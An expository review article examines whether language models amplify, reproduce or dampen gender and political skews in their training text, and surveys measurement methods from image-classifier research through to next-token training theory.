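# Whether language models amplify the value and ideological skews of their training text

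## What it means to amplify, reproduce or dampen a skew

A large language model is a program that produces text after training on a very large body of text. That text never covers people and opinions evenly, and an uneven share of one group, position or value is called a skew. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) found in *How Far Can Bias Go?* that only 28 of 220 occupations occur more often with female words than with male ones in Dolma, an open collection of mostly English documents. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) counted more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all six training datasets they examined in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. Model output has skews too. A model amplifies a skew if its output leans further than its training text did, reproduces it if the output leans equally far, and dampens it if the output leans less.

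Whether models amplify a skew or only reproduce it affects how it can be corrected. If they only reproduce it, less skewed training text should lead to less skewed output. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) think such text is unlikely to be enough, partly because they hold that models are "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias".

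Training begins with next-token prediction. The model receives a passage from a body of text, called the corpus, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model with no other training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives and often fails to follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example answers, and then on judgements about which of two answers is better.

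Even after post-training, a model outputs only a probability for each possible next token. A decoding rule then chooses the token, for instance by drawing one at random according to those probabilities or by always taking the most likely one. With a decoding setting called temperature below 1, likely tokens are chosen even more often than those probabilities imply. A skew in the output can therefore come from the corpus, post-training or decoding, and researchers cannot separate these sources by testing only the finished assistant.

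### The three cases

Suppose 66% of the cooking scenes in a corpus show a woman at the stove, and a model trained on that corpus writes a few thousand cooking scenes. If 84% of the model's scenes show a woman at the stove, the model amplifies the skew. If 66% do, it reproduces the skew, and if 55% do, it dampens the skew.

The figures 66 and 84 come from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied a model that labels photographs and does not generate text. The paper's bias score for an activity and a group is the number of times the activity occurs with that group, divided by the number of times it occurs with any group. With two groups, a score above one half means the activity is skewed towards that group. If the training data is skewed towards a group, the model amplifies the skew when that group's score is higher in the model's predictions than in the training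 data.

Later work mostly still uses subtraction but applies it to different quantities. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English language learners, subtracts the gap between groups in the data from the gap between groups in the predictions. For the cooking scenes, the gap is 68 points in the predictions and 32 in the data, so this measure gives 36, while the difference in shares gives 18. Both numbers describe the same result, so amplification figures from different papers need to be converted before they are compared. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) applies the idea to models that write, and examines whether captioning models' captions are more biased than the human captions in their training set.

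This comparison assumes that the training data and the model's output cover the same kind of scene. Zhao and colleagues assume that their evaluation pictures follow the same distribution as their training pictures, but prompts to a language model may not match its training text in this way. If most cooking in the corpus happens in home kitchens and the prompt mentions a restaurant, even a model that reproduced the corpus's proportions exactly would depart from 66%, because the share is different in the corpus's restaurant scenes.

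An output of 40% women is better described as a reversal than as amplification, reproduction or dampening. It is closer to an even split than 66% is, but with men in the majority, and "dampening" would hide that change. Reversal happens in practice. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) identified a group of occupations in which men hold most of the jobs in the United States, but the base model tested tended to assume a woman.

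### Compared with what

That last comparison used employment figures rather than the corpus as its baseline. Researchers use three baselines. Comparing a model's output with the corpus directly tests whether training exaggerates a skew. Comparing it with official statistics, such as the share of women in each occupation, shows whether the output misdescribes the world. No official figures exist for opinions, so researchers use people's survey answers instead. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) notes that surveys also allow comparison with particular social groups, when the survey reports results for them.

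One output can get a different verdict from each. Take a model that makes 25% of its fictional surgeons women, with invented figures for the baselines:

| Baseline | Share of women | What an output of 25% does to the male skew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surgeons in the corpus | 20% | dampens it |
| Surgeons as survey respondents picture them | 25% | reproduces it |
| Surgeons in employment statistics | 30% | amplifies it |

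The corpus exaggerates the skew in the employment statistics, and the model halves that exaggeration. Someone who compared the model's output only with the statistics would wrongly conclude that the model exaggerates the skew.

Such mix-ups are common in the literature. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that effects in model output are typically "exaggerated relative to the training data and the humans who produced it", which combines two baselines in one claim. Of the five works they cite for it, one concerns image generators. Two others test for cognitive dissonance and for biases in moral decisions, and elsewhere in the article they cite the same two for a statement about exaggeration relative to human data. They also note that researchers did nearly all of the work they review without access to training data. That is a fair complaint about the companies, but it also means that the part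 of the claim about training data has little support.

Measuring how far a model departs from its corpus, the workforce or an even split does not show which of these it ought to match. Gadhia and colleagues, for example, use US labour statistics as a reference point but say explicitly that they do not regard them as a target for models.

### Shift and stretch

With many occupations or many policies, a model can depart from its corpus in two ways that a single average tends to blur. A shift moves everything in one direction, so that every occupation becomes, say, more male. A stretch moves each item away from the middle: male occupations become more male and female ones more female. With invented shares of women:

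| Occupation | Corpus | After a shift | After a stretch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | 80% | 70% | 95% |
| Librarian | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| Lawyer | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Mechanic | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The stretch amplifies all four skews. The shift amplifies the male skew of lawyers and mechanics, dampens the female skew of nurses, and removes the female skew of librarians.

A study's formula determines whether it detects the shift or the stretch. Thaler and colleagues subtract the share of women in the corpus from the share in the output and average over occupations. On the invented data, this gives −10 points for the shift and 0 for the stretch, because women's gains among nurses and librarians cancel their losses among lawyers and mechanics. Zhao and colleagues average the change in the share of whichever gender was already the majority in the corpus, such as women for nurses and men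 for mechanics. This gives +10 points for the stretch and 0 for the shift. A model can therefore score zero on one of these measures even if it doubles every stereotype or makes the whole workforce more male.

Real corpora are less balanced than this example. In Dolma, for instance, most occupations already lean male, so a further shift towards men appears on both measures. The average alone doesn't show whether the few occupations that lean female also shifted towards men.

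The sign of the first measure also causes confusion because it tracks the share of women. Thaler and colleagues write in one place that their base model amplifies gender bias and in another that it "de-amplifies women". Both phrases describe the same finding, that women were scarce in the corpus and even less common in the output.

Whether a shift is uniform across occupations also depends on the scale used to measure it. Statisticians often work with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. Doubling the odds of a female character raises an occupation at 50% to 67%, but one at 10% to only 18%. Gadhia and colleagues report odds ratios, so an effect that is constant on their scale changes the percentages for some occupations much more than for others.

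### Why a correlation cannot settle the question

Many studies that compare a corpus with a model report a correlation, but a high correlation doesn't show that the model reproduces the corpus's stances at their original strength. Suppose a stance score runs from −1 (always opposes a policy) to 1 (always supports it), and the documents in a corpus score −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 on three policies. One model trained on them doubles every stance, scoring −0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and another halves every stance, scoring −0.1, 0.05 and 0.15. Both models' scores have a correlation of exactly 1 with the corpus scores.

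A third model's scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 also correlate perfectly with those of the corpus. But each is 0.3 higher, so the model supports a policy that the corpus opposed.

A straight line separates these cases:

model stance = offset + slope × corpus stance

A slope above 1 stretches the stances apart, a slope between 0 and 1 pulls them together, and a nonzero offset shifts them. Exact reproduction requires a slope of 1 and an offset of 0. The correlation measures only how closely the points fit a straight line, not the line's steepness or offset.

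Laboratory scientists met this problem long ago when comparing new instruments with old ones. *Strategies to enhance graphic and results interpretation of a regression-based approach* gives the example of a method whose readings are exactly twice the reference values but still correlate perfectly with them. A common remedy is Lin's concordance coefficient. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* explains that this coefficient multiplies the correlation by a penalty for differences in spread and average. The penalty is the same for doubling and halving, so the first two models above both have a concordance of about 0.8. Concordance can therefore show that a model and its corpus disagree, but the slope is needed to show which is more extreme.

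The slope measures amplification only if the training text and the model's output are scored on the same scale. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* uses the example of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. These correlate perfectly, but the slope of 1.8 reflects the difference in units rather than any amplification.

Political stances raise this difficulty. Ceron and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.88 between training data and model answers over eight policy issues, but they don't report a slope. To score the training data, they used a classifier to mark documents as supporting or opposing a policy, then divided the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones by the sum of the two. To score the models, they averaged the models' answers to statements from European voting-advice websites. A document score of 0.4 therefore means that 70%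 of the documents that take a side support the policy. A model score of 0.4 depends on which statements the websites included, and a milder or more radical set would probably give a different score for the same model. Base models also often answer inconsistently, which pulls their scores towards zero and would look like dampening on a graph.

The cleanest way to compare a model with its corpus is probably to have the model write documents and run the same classifier on both. This is easier for gender than for politics, since a list of gendered words works on any text, but how the words are counted still matters. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words sentence by sentence in the corpus, but they classified the model's responses as wholes and discarded those that mentioned both genders. Discarding mixed texts can by itself push a gender's share away from 50%.

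### Other uses of the word

Some work on "amplification" in language models doesn't compare the model with a corpus. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) studied the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a post-trained model. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Tam fed the model 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained a simple classifier to identify the author's party from the activations. This gave a direction in the middle of the network that separated Republican and Democratic tweets well. Tam then pushed the activations along that direction, by 15 to 30% of their size, while the model was writing. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model wrote that the policy would provide comprehensive insurance for every American after a push to the left, and that it would be "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right.

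Tam aptly calls the push amplification, but the experimenter sets its strength. The result shows that the model has a usable representation of partisanship, not that it is more partisan than its corpus. Tam mentions the corpus only as one possible source of a leftward lean that remained after the direction was removed.

The mirror in the same article's title is a model that reflects a user's inferred identity back at the user. The article also describes social media as amplifying content, meaning that more people see it. Both are real concerns, but they are separate from whether a model amplifies the skew of its training text. A model that agreed with every user could have no lean of its own on average. A model that reproduced the skew of its corpus exactly would still spread that skew to more readers as its audience grew.

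### A finding borrowed from vision

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a family of 16 language models with public training data, described bias amplification as "one of the best established phenomena" in the study of bias in deep learning. The three works it cited for this, including that of Zhao and colleagues, all concern vision models. In the same passage, Biderman and colleagues acknowledged that "virtually nothing" was known about how biases develop during training. Their experiment, which replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones late in training, tested whether the corpus influences a language model, and a corpus can influence a model without the model exaggerating anything.

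The evidence from vision models does not automatically apply to language models, because the model behind the cooking figures had to choose a single best description of each photograph. A language model can write the same scene a thousand times and, if its probabilities are accurate and the decoding rule preserves them, put a woman in about 660 of them. The claim that language models amplify skews therefore needs evidence from language models and from corpora that researchers can read.

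## How image classifiers were found to exaggerate their data, and why

Zhao and colleagues measured the rise from 66% to 84% women among cooks on imSitu, a collection of photographs. Each photograph is labeled with a verb, such as cooking, and with who or what fills the verb's roles, which for cooking include the person cooking, the food and the tool. They kept the 212 verbs for things that people do, which left about 60,000 of the 125,000 photographs, and trained a model to fill in the verb and the roles for photographs it had not seen. They ran a second test on MS-COCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object but none for gender. They took the gender from the five captions that accompany each picture, discarded pictures whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman, and kept the 66 objects that appear often enough with people.

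Both collections leaned male before any training. Men outnumbered women for 64.6% of the imSitu verbs and 86.6% of the COCO objects. With b* for the bias score (a gender's share of the people shown with an activity or object) in the training data and b̃ for the score in the model's predictions, the average over all activities is

mean amplification = (1 / number of activities) × sum of (b̃ − b*)

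where the sum takes each activity with its majority gender in training.

On imSitu the mean was 0.050, so the majority gender gained 5 points on average. On COCO it was 0.036, though a table in the same article gives 0.032. The average gain was larger where the training data was more lopsided, at 7.2 points for verbs with more than 70% of one gender and 8.1 points for the corresponding COCO objects. Some individual shifts were much larger. Men made up 40% of the people serving in the training photographs but 12% in the predictions, and their share of the people tuning rose from 88% to 100%.

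Yet only 45.75% of the imSitu verbs became more skewed. The rest didn't change or became less skewed, so for the mean over all verbs to reach 5 points, the verbs that became more skewed must have gained at least 11 points on average. Some of this change is probably noise, because a typical verb was scored on fewer than 60 held-out photographs, and chance alone can easily move a share by 6 points in a sample that small. Chance doesn't systematically raise the majority gender's share, so it can't explain the average increase, but it does make the smaller changes for single verbs hard to interpret.

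The task was also difficult. The model predicted both the verb and a given role correctly only about 24% of the time. When a model can't identify what a photograph shows, the best basis for a prediction is which things usually occur together.

### Correcting the labels as a batch

Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification without retraining the model. Normally, the model picks the highest-scoring description for each photograph separately. They added a "corpus-level constraint" that applies to the whole batch and keeps the share of men in the predictions for every verb within 5 percentage points of the share in the training data.

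b* − 0.05 ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ b* + 0.05

Such a rule applies to the photographs as a group, so their algorithm works in rounds. It labels every photograph and checks the share of each gender for each verb. If there are too many women among the cooks, it slightly lowers the score of "woman" for cooking and labels everything again, for up to 100 rounds. Photographs where the two genders had nearly equal scores change label first.

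On test photographs, the mean fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for imSitu and from 0.040 to 0.021 for COCO. Accuracy dropped by only 0.13 and 0.02 of a percentage point, respectively. But men's share of the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, still well below the 28% that the rule required.

### What the first score got wrong

Most of the amplification on COCO came from the model answering "man" too often. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) examined the model's released predictions and found that it labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when 71.2% were men. When they adjusted the cutoff for answering "man" so that the predicted share matched the real one, mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, a much larger improvement than the batch rule had achieved.

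This is a general shift toward "man" rather than an exaggeration of each object's existing skew. If the extra 4.4 points had spread evenly over the objects, they would have raised measured amplification by 4.4 points for the 86.6% of objects that lean male and lowered it by 4.4 for the others. The mean would be about 3.2 points, most of the 4.0 in the original result. A model that predicts "man" slightly too often for every object therefore looks as if it exaggerates stereotypes, because most of COCO's objects lean male.

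The score also confuses a common group with an associated one. Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with invented counts, given here with painting as the activity:

| | Paint | Do not paint | Share who paint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Women | 20 | 10 | 67% |

Men are 30 of the 50 painters, so painting counts as a male activity under the original score. But men are the majority of painters only because the data contains three times as many men as women. A woman in this data is twice as likely as a man to paint. A model that gets everyone's gender right and labels every woman and no man as painting exaggerates this real association as far as possible. Yet men's share of the predicted painters falls from 60% to zero, so the original score is −0.6, which would mean strong dampening.

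Wang and Russakovsky's replacement first checks whether a group and an activity occur together more often than they would by chance. Men who paint are 25% of everyone in the table. If gender and painting were unrelated they would be 31%, which is the 75% who are men multiplied by the 42% who paint. Men and painting are therefore negatively associated. The measure then takes the change in each group's rate:

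P(predicted to paint | group) − P(paints | group)

The measure keeps the sign of this change for a positive association and reverses it for a negative one. Men go from 33% to 0%, a change of −0.33, which is reversed to +0.33. Women go from 67% to 100%, a change of +0.33, which keeps its sign. The average is +0.33, which correctly indicates amplification, whereas the original score had the wrong sign.

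In the COCO image collection, men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the original score treated ovens as associated with men. But men make up an even larger share of the whole collection, so ovens are actually associated with women. The model exaggerated that association by 10 points, and the original score counted the change as a reduction in bias.

The measure is called directional because it separates wrongly predicting an activity from the person's gender from wrongly predicting gender from the activity. For the second kind of mistake, it compares P(predicted group | activity) with P(group | activity). For example, men accompanied 70% of keyboards in the training data and 83% in the predictions. When a picture actually contained a man, the model predicted a keyboard less often than it should have. When a picture actually contained a keyboard, the model predicted a man 78% of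 the time instead of 70%. The error was in predicting gender, so a better keyboard detector would not have helped.

Under this directional measure, a classifier that makes no mistakes has zero amplification, however skewed the data. That works for photographs, which each have a right answer. Wang and Russakovsky point out that a sentence with a blank has no right answer, so the experimenter has to choose what to compare the model's answers with. They had BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, choose pronouns for occupations. The same choices amplified the skew by 0.137 relative to an even split between "he" and "she", and by 0.037 relative to Wikipedia, part of BERT's training text, with a margin of error nearly as large as the second figure. Relative to US employment figures, the result was −0.125. Despite the negative figure, BERT still leaned towards "he" overall, which amplified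 the skew of some occupations and reduced that of others.

### Later measures

Two later measures address things that the directional one misses. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, looked at combinations of attributes. In imSitu, men appear more often than women in images of unloading and in indoor scenes, but women appear more often in images of unloading indoors, because the men tend to unload packages outside while the women unload laundry or dishes. A model can exploit such a combination even if each attribute is balanced on its own. They also found a model in which one attribute's score rose by 0.61 and another's fell by 0.60, so the average was near zero. To prevent this cancelling, they average the sizes of the changes and ignore their signs, but the result no longer shows whether the model amplified or dampened the skew.

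In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) train a small separate model to guess a person's activity from their gender, once with the true activities and once with the classifier's predicted ones. If the model guesses the predicted activities more accurately, the classifier has tied activity to gender more closely than the data did. The score is the difference between the two success rates divided by their sum, so it lies between −1 and 1. They also calculate it in the other direction, guessing gender from activity. The score builds on a measure of leakage by Wang and colleagues (2019), which could not separate the two directions.

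Measuring predictability is meant to catch skews that nobody labelled. Tokas and colleagues imagine a version of imSitu in which half the cooks are women, but most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men don't. Because the gender counts are balanced, the measures of Zhao and colleagues and of Wang and Russakovsky detect no skew in the data. The classifier can still learn to associate hairnets with women and cooking.

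All of these measures vary from one training run to the next. Wang and Russakovsky found that models trained identically except for their random starting point can have almost the same accuracy but clearly different amplification. Early work on amplification mostly reported figures from single runs, which should carry a wide margin of error.

### Why the best classifier overpredicts the majority

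A classifier can amplify a skew without any flaw in its training. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple case with only two classes of unequal size. They defined amplification as the share of cases that the classifier assigns to the larger class, minus that class's true share.

Each case comes with a measurement that follows a bell curve. The curve has the same width for both classes but a different centre. Let D be the distance between the centres in standard deviations, and let p be the true share of the majority class. The most accurate classifier possible then assigns this share of cases to the majority:

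1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

When p = 0.75 and D = 0.5, the odds before any measurement are 3 to 1 in favour of the majority, so the classifier should choose the minority only when the measurement favours it by more than 3 to 1. Evidence that strong is rare, because the centres are only half a standard deviation apart and the two curves overlap heavily. The formula gives β = −2.20, so the two values of z are −1.95 and −2.45. To be assigned to the minority, a case must measure more than 1.95 standard deviations beyond the minority's centre, on the side away from the majority. Only 2.6% of minority cases and 0.7% of majority cases do, which is 1.2% of all cases after weighting by class size. The classifier therefore assigns 98.8% of cases to a class that makes up 75%, an amplification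 of nearly 24 points.

The classifier is still right 75.1% of the time, barely better than one that ignores the measurement and always answers "majority". Moving the cutoff so that exactly a quarter of the cases receive the minority label would lower its accuracy to about 69%. Leino and colleagues call such amplification unavoidable because, when the evidence is weak, matching the proportions in the data means making more mistakes.

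Better evidence makes the problem disappear, as the same formula shows for other distances, still with a true majority of 75%:

| Distance between classes | Share assigned to the majority | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 94.5% |

If the two classes are equally common, the best classifier doesn't overpredict either one, however close together they are. Real data roughly fits the formula. On a data set about drug use, with a majority of 78% and classes 0.86 apart, a classifier of this type overpredicted the majority by 12 points. On breast cancer data, with a majority of 63% and classes 1.81 apart, it overpredicted the majority by 2 points.

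The same logic plausibly applies to photographs of cooks. If the person is hard to make out, a classifier must rely mostly on the kitchen, and its best guess is "woman" every time. Wang and Russakovsky tested something close to this by hiding the people in COCO pictures. The amplification from guessing gender based on surrounding objects was 0.027 when the people were visible and 0.049 when they were fully masked.

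### Too much weight on weak clues

Leino and colleagues also found amplification that better training can remove. It comes from gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors.

Leino and colleagues built data with two equally common classes, so that the best classifier would have no skew. Each class had one strong clue in its favour, but there were also many weak clues that all pointed to the same class. A weak clue should have very little influence on the decision. Gradient descent finds the right weights when it has enough data, but with little data it gives the weak clues too much weight. Each has little effect alone, but together they make the model assign cases from the other class to the favoured one. With 1,000 weak clues, the trained model overpredicted the favoured class by 24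 points. A comparable classifier trained by a different method showed little of this effect, which is why they attribute it to gradient descent and not to the data alone.

The same thing seems to happen in real networks. A network that labelled celebrity photographs "attractive" or "not attractive" overpredicted one label by 7.7 points, although the labels were split almost evenly. When Leino and colleagues removed all but the most influential features from its last layer, the excess fell to 0.2 points and accuracy rose slightly. On a data set of prostate measurements, the same change reduced the excess from 47 points to 10 and raised accuracy from 53% to 90%. Correcting amplification that comes from a real shortage of evidence, by contrast, lowers accuracy.

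### An artificial group

Gender in photographs is correlated with clothing, setting and much else, so it is hard to tell which property of a data set causes the amplification. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) replaced gender with a group whose membership they could control completely. They took standard collections of small images, divided the kinds of object at random into a positive and a negative class, and inverted some of the images. Inversion has no natural connection to what an image depicts, so they could set howரongly it was correlated with class by inverting a share 1/2 − ε of the positive images and 1/2 + ε of the negative ones.

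With ε = 0.3, for instance, 20% of positive and 80% of negative images are inverted, so an inverted image is negative four times out of five. Leino and colleagues' argument applies inside this group even though the two classes are equally common overall. If the object is hard to recognise, "negative" is the best guess for every inverted image.

Hall and colleagues used Wang and Russakovsky's measure and averaged over many training runs. The networks could not amplify skew at ε = 0, where the data had none, or at ε = 0.5, where it was already at its maximum. Between those values, they consistently amplified the skew, usually by more as the skew in the data increased, until it came close to the maximum.

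Amplification was high for small networks, lower for medium ones and higher again for large ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, while a large one can detect both the object and the inversion, and uses the inversion to become more confident. They found the same pattern when they varied weight decay, a training setting that limits what a network can learn by discouraging large internal numbers. Amplification was lowest at a slightly different setting from the one that gave the best accuracy.

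Once the training set was reasonably large, adding more images reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, probably because the networks memorised incidental details of the few images and never learned the general link between inversion and class.

Amplification may be connected with calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and the frequencies that occur. An overconfident model is right less than 90% of the time when it assigns a probability of 90%. Overconfidence and amplification rose together among the larger networks but moved in opposite directions among the small ones. Hall and colleagues describe the relation as weak, and it would be wrong to treat overconfidence as the general explanation.

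Hall and colleagues' best-supported explanation is that amplification depends on whether the inversion or the object is easier to recognise. Early in training, the networks quickly became accurate on images whose inversion matched the usual pattern but did badly on the rest. Amplification was strongest then and declined as the networks learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the networks predicted the inversion and the object served as the group, the networks dampened the skew early in training instead of amplifying it.

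They then varied the difficulty directly by blending two pictures into one, where one picture set the class and the other the group. When the class picture was clearer, the networks dampened the skew. As the group picture came to dominate, they began to amplify it, by increasing amounts. The same kind of network, trained on equally skewed data, can therefore dampen or amplify the skew depending on whether the class or the group is harder to recognize. Hall and colleagues limit their conclusions to images with two classes and two groups, and list language modelling among the areas that still need study.

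### Learning the majority first

The burst of amplification early in training has a mathematical explanation. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split a model's total error into a part from a majority group and a much smaller part from a minority. They call a model "stereotypical" if it has settled where it would have without the minority. Under their assumptions, every stereotypical model lies very close to one that takes the minority into account. The smaller the minority's contribution to the error, the closer the two models are.

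They illustrate the consequences with a model that has one adjustable number, x. The majority's error is smallest at x = 0 and the minority's at x = c. The minority carries 1% of the majority's weight, so the best compromise is just under 0.01c. Starting from −2c and moving in typical small steps, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach 0, the stereotypical answer, and roughly another 230 to close 90% of the remaining gap to the best compromise. By then the total error has almost stopped falling, so anyone watching only the total would probably have stopped training already.

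Real networks show a similar delay. Bachoc and colleagues trained an image network on data with a 3% minority, first on the majority alone and then on all the data. The second stage changed the network's parameters by only 0.6% but took about 470 passes through the data. In another test, they reduced one of ten image classes to 1% of its normal size. A standard network needed nearly four times as long to reach 90% accuracy on that class as to reach 90% overall. On census data, where women with high incomes were 3% of the cases, it took about five times as long. Larger networks caught up faster but still showed a delay.

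These figures measure accuracy on the training data, not the share of each label in the output. The two are indirectly connected, because until the network has learned the rare class, it assigns examples of that class to other classes, which then appear too often.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use the word for a quantity that is further still from the cooking figures. They study a simplified model that predicts a number for members of two groups. First they train a separate model for each group and note the gap between the groups' errors. Then they train one model on both groups and note the gap again. The skew counts as amplified if the shared model's gap is the larger of the two:

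amplification = gap with one shared model / gap with separate models

A value above 1 means that sharing a model has made the groups' treatment less equal. It does not show whether the model predicts higher or lower numbers than the data contains.

Subramonian and colleagues' theory predicts that amplification can happen even if the groups are equally large and the data contains no misleading association. If the data has more features than examples, amplification peaks when the model has about as many adjustable numbers as there are examples. Training one model on both groups can also narrow the gap between them. In a test with coloured digits, the researchers gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour did much worse on green than on red, but a single network trained on both colours did about equally well on each, because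 it could learn from the cleaner red digits.

The two theories appear to disagree about training time. Bachoc and colleagues recommend training for longer, so that the model has time to learn the minority. Subramonian and colleagues find that, for models with more adjustable numbers than examples, longer training increases amplification until it levels off. Part of the conflict arises because the theories measure different quantities, since a network can reach 90% accuracy on a minority's training examples while still making more errors on new examples from that group. Hall and colleagues' networks fit neither account perfectly, because their amplification fell for most of the training and then rose slightly at the end. Training for longer is therefore not a reliable way to avoid amplification in general.

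### One label per case

The classifiers in these experiments calculate a score or probability for every possible answer, then output only the top answer as a hard label. A photograph given a 66% chance of showing a woman and one given a 99% chance each count as one woman.

In Leino and colleagues' ideal case, all of the amplification comes from turning probabilities into labels. The best classifier's probabilities for the majority class average exactly 75%, the true share. The share rises to 98.8% only when the classifier gives each case its more probable label. Drawing each label at random according to those probabilities would avoid the increase. Wang and Russakovsky's correction of the COCO model also changed this step, by moving the cutoff for assigning labels without changing the scores.

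The other causes make the probabilities themselves wrong. A network may give weak clues too much weight, or may so far have learned only the majority. In either case, drawing labels at random according to those probabilities would carry the error into the output.

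## Whether a model trained to predict text should copy its proportions

A language model usually writes by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. This is the step that would have removed the amplification from Leino and colleagues' ideal classifier, and it is the reason to expect that a base model reproduces the skews of its corpus. The argument has four premises:

1. The quantity that training minimises is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus.
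2. Training comes close to that minimum.
3. The decoding rule draws tokens from those probabilities without changing them.
4. The prompt resembles passages in the corpus.

Suppose that in the corpus, "she" follows the words "The cook said that" 60% of the time and "he" follows them 40%. If all four premises hold, the model also writes "she" about 60% of the time. Only the premise about the minimum is a theorem. Whether the others hold depends on the model and on how people use it.

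### Why exaggeration raises the loss

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For each token in the corpus, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and the loss is the average over all tokens. Take a context that only two words ever follow, "she" with frequency p and "he" with frequency 1 − p. If the model gives "she" the probability q, its average loss in this context is

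L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and the slope of this curve is

L′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is always positive, so the loss falls while q is below p, rises when q is above p, and reaches its minimum at q = p. With p = 0.6, the loss is 0.673 at q = 0.6, 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.984 at q = 0.9. As q approaches 1, the loss grows without limit because "he" still appears 40% of the time and the model gives it almost no probability.

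A score that counts correct guesses rewards exaggeration, which cross-entropy penalises. Someone who always guesses "she" is right 60% of the time, while someone who guesses "she" and "he" in the corpus's proportions is right only 52% of the time.

The result also holds for more than two words. The gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero only if they are identical. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses this to explain why next-token training tends to make a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data.

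### Biased because they are language models

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025), the computational linguist Philip Resnik uses the same mathematics to argue against current language models. He defines a language model as an approximation to the probabilities of human text, and a good one as a close approximation. Human text reflects its writers' beliefs, including their stereotypes, so a model that approximates the text well will probably pick up the stereotypes too.

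Resnik's main example is the word "nurse". Nurses in general work in healthcare, and they are likely to wear blue at work and a dress to a formal occasion. Working in healthcare is part of what the word means. Blue clothing is a harmless regularity, but assuming that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit is unacceptable, even if the statistics support it. He argues that next-token training cannot distinguish these facts, because all three are just patterns of words that occur together.

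This claim is too strong for the first distinction, between a definition and a tendency. Text mentions many male nurses and almost no nurses who have nothing to do with healthcare, so the frequencies partly separate the two. But they don't show which tendencies are acceptable to act on, which is the distinction Resnik mainly needs. He admits he has no proof that models fail to learn that distinction.

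Resnik's argument supports reproduction, not amplification. By his standard, a model that exaggerated the link between nurses and women would be a worse language model than one that copied it. He mentions amplification as a possible result of attempts to remove bias. Under his definition, a model is harmfully biased if it uses information that it ought not to use, such as a person's gender, so a model that matched its corpus perfectly could still be harmfully biased.

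Part of his account allows for output that is more skewed than the text. Models associate words that never appear together if both appear with the same other words. An occupation that never appears alongside a pronoun in the corpus could therefore take on the gender associated with similar occupations. But nothing in his argument implies that these borrowed associations are stronger than the originals.

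Resnik calls harmful bias inevitable, but he lists assumptions behind that conclusion, including that developers train on a huge and essentially unselected sample of human text. He accepts that the conclusion could change if they selected the text. That fits well with the idea that models reproduce the skews of their training text, since a model that copies its text should be less skewed when the text is.

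### Rare contexts

The proof assumes the model can assign a separate probability for every context. Real models have a limited number of parameters, and many contexts appear only a few times in their training text, so the models have to treat similar contexts alike.

Suppose a model can't tell two occupations apart. One appears in 900 sentences, 20% of them about women, and the other in 100 sentences, 60% of them about women. The model minimizes its loss by predicting the pooled share, 24% women, for both. The common occupation hardly changes, but the rare one goes from mostly female to mostly male. The share of women across all sentences is still correct. But an average that counts each occupation once, like the one Thaler and colleagues use, falls from 40% to 24%, which looks like a general shift towards men. If only 5% of the rare occupation's sentences were about women, the model would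 raise that share and the skew would shrink.

Researchers who study language learning say a learner who overuses the dominant form is "regularising", and one who copies the proportions is "probability matching". People do both. In *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (2017), 22 participants gave completely regular answers when the material was words, but only 6 did when it was marbles.

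Neural networks also seem to fall back on general patterns when examples are scarce. *On the Diachronic Stability of Irregularity in Inflectional Morphology* (2018) found that rare irregular forms drifted towards the regular pattern in a small network that learned inflected word forms. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark for rare words, found that models generally did worse on rarer words, except on its test of grammatical agreement. Models may be able to apply a general rule to a word they have hardly seen, which would explain the exception.

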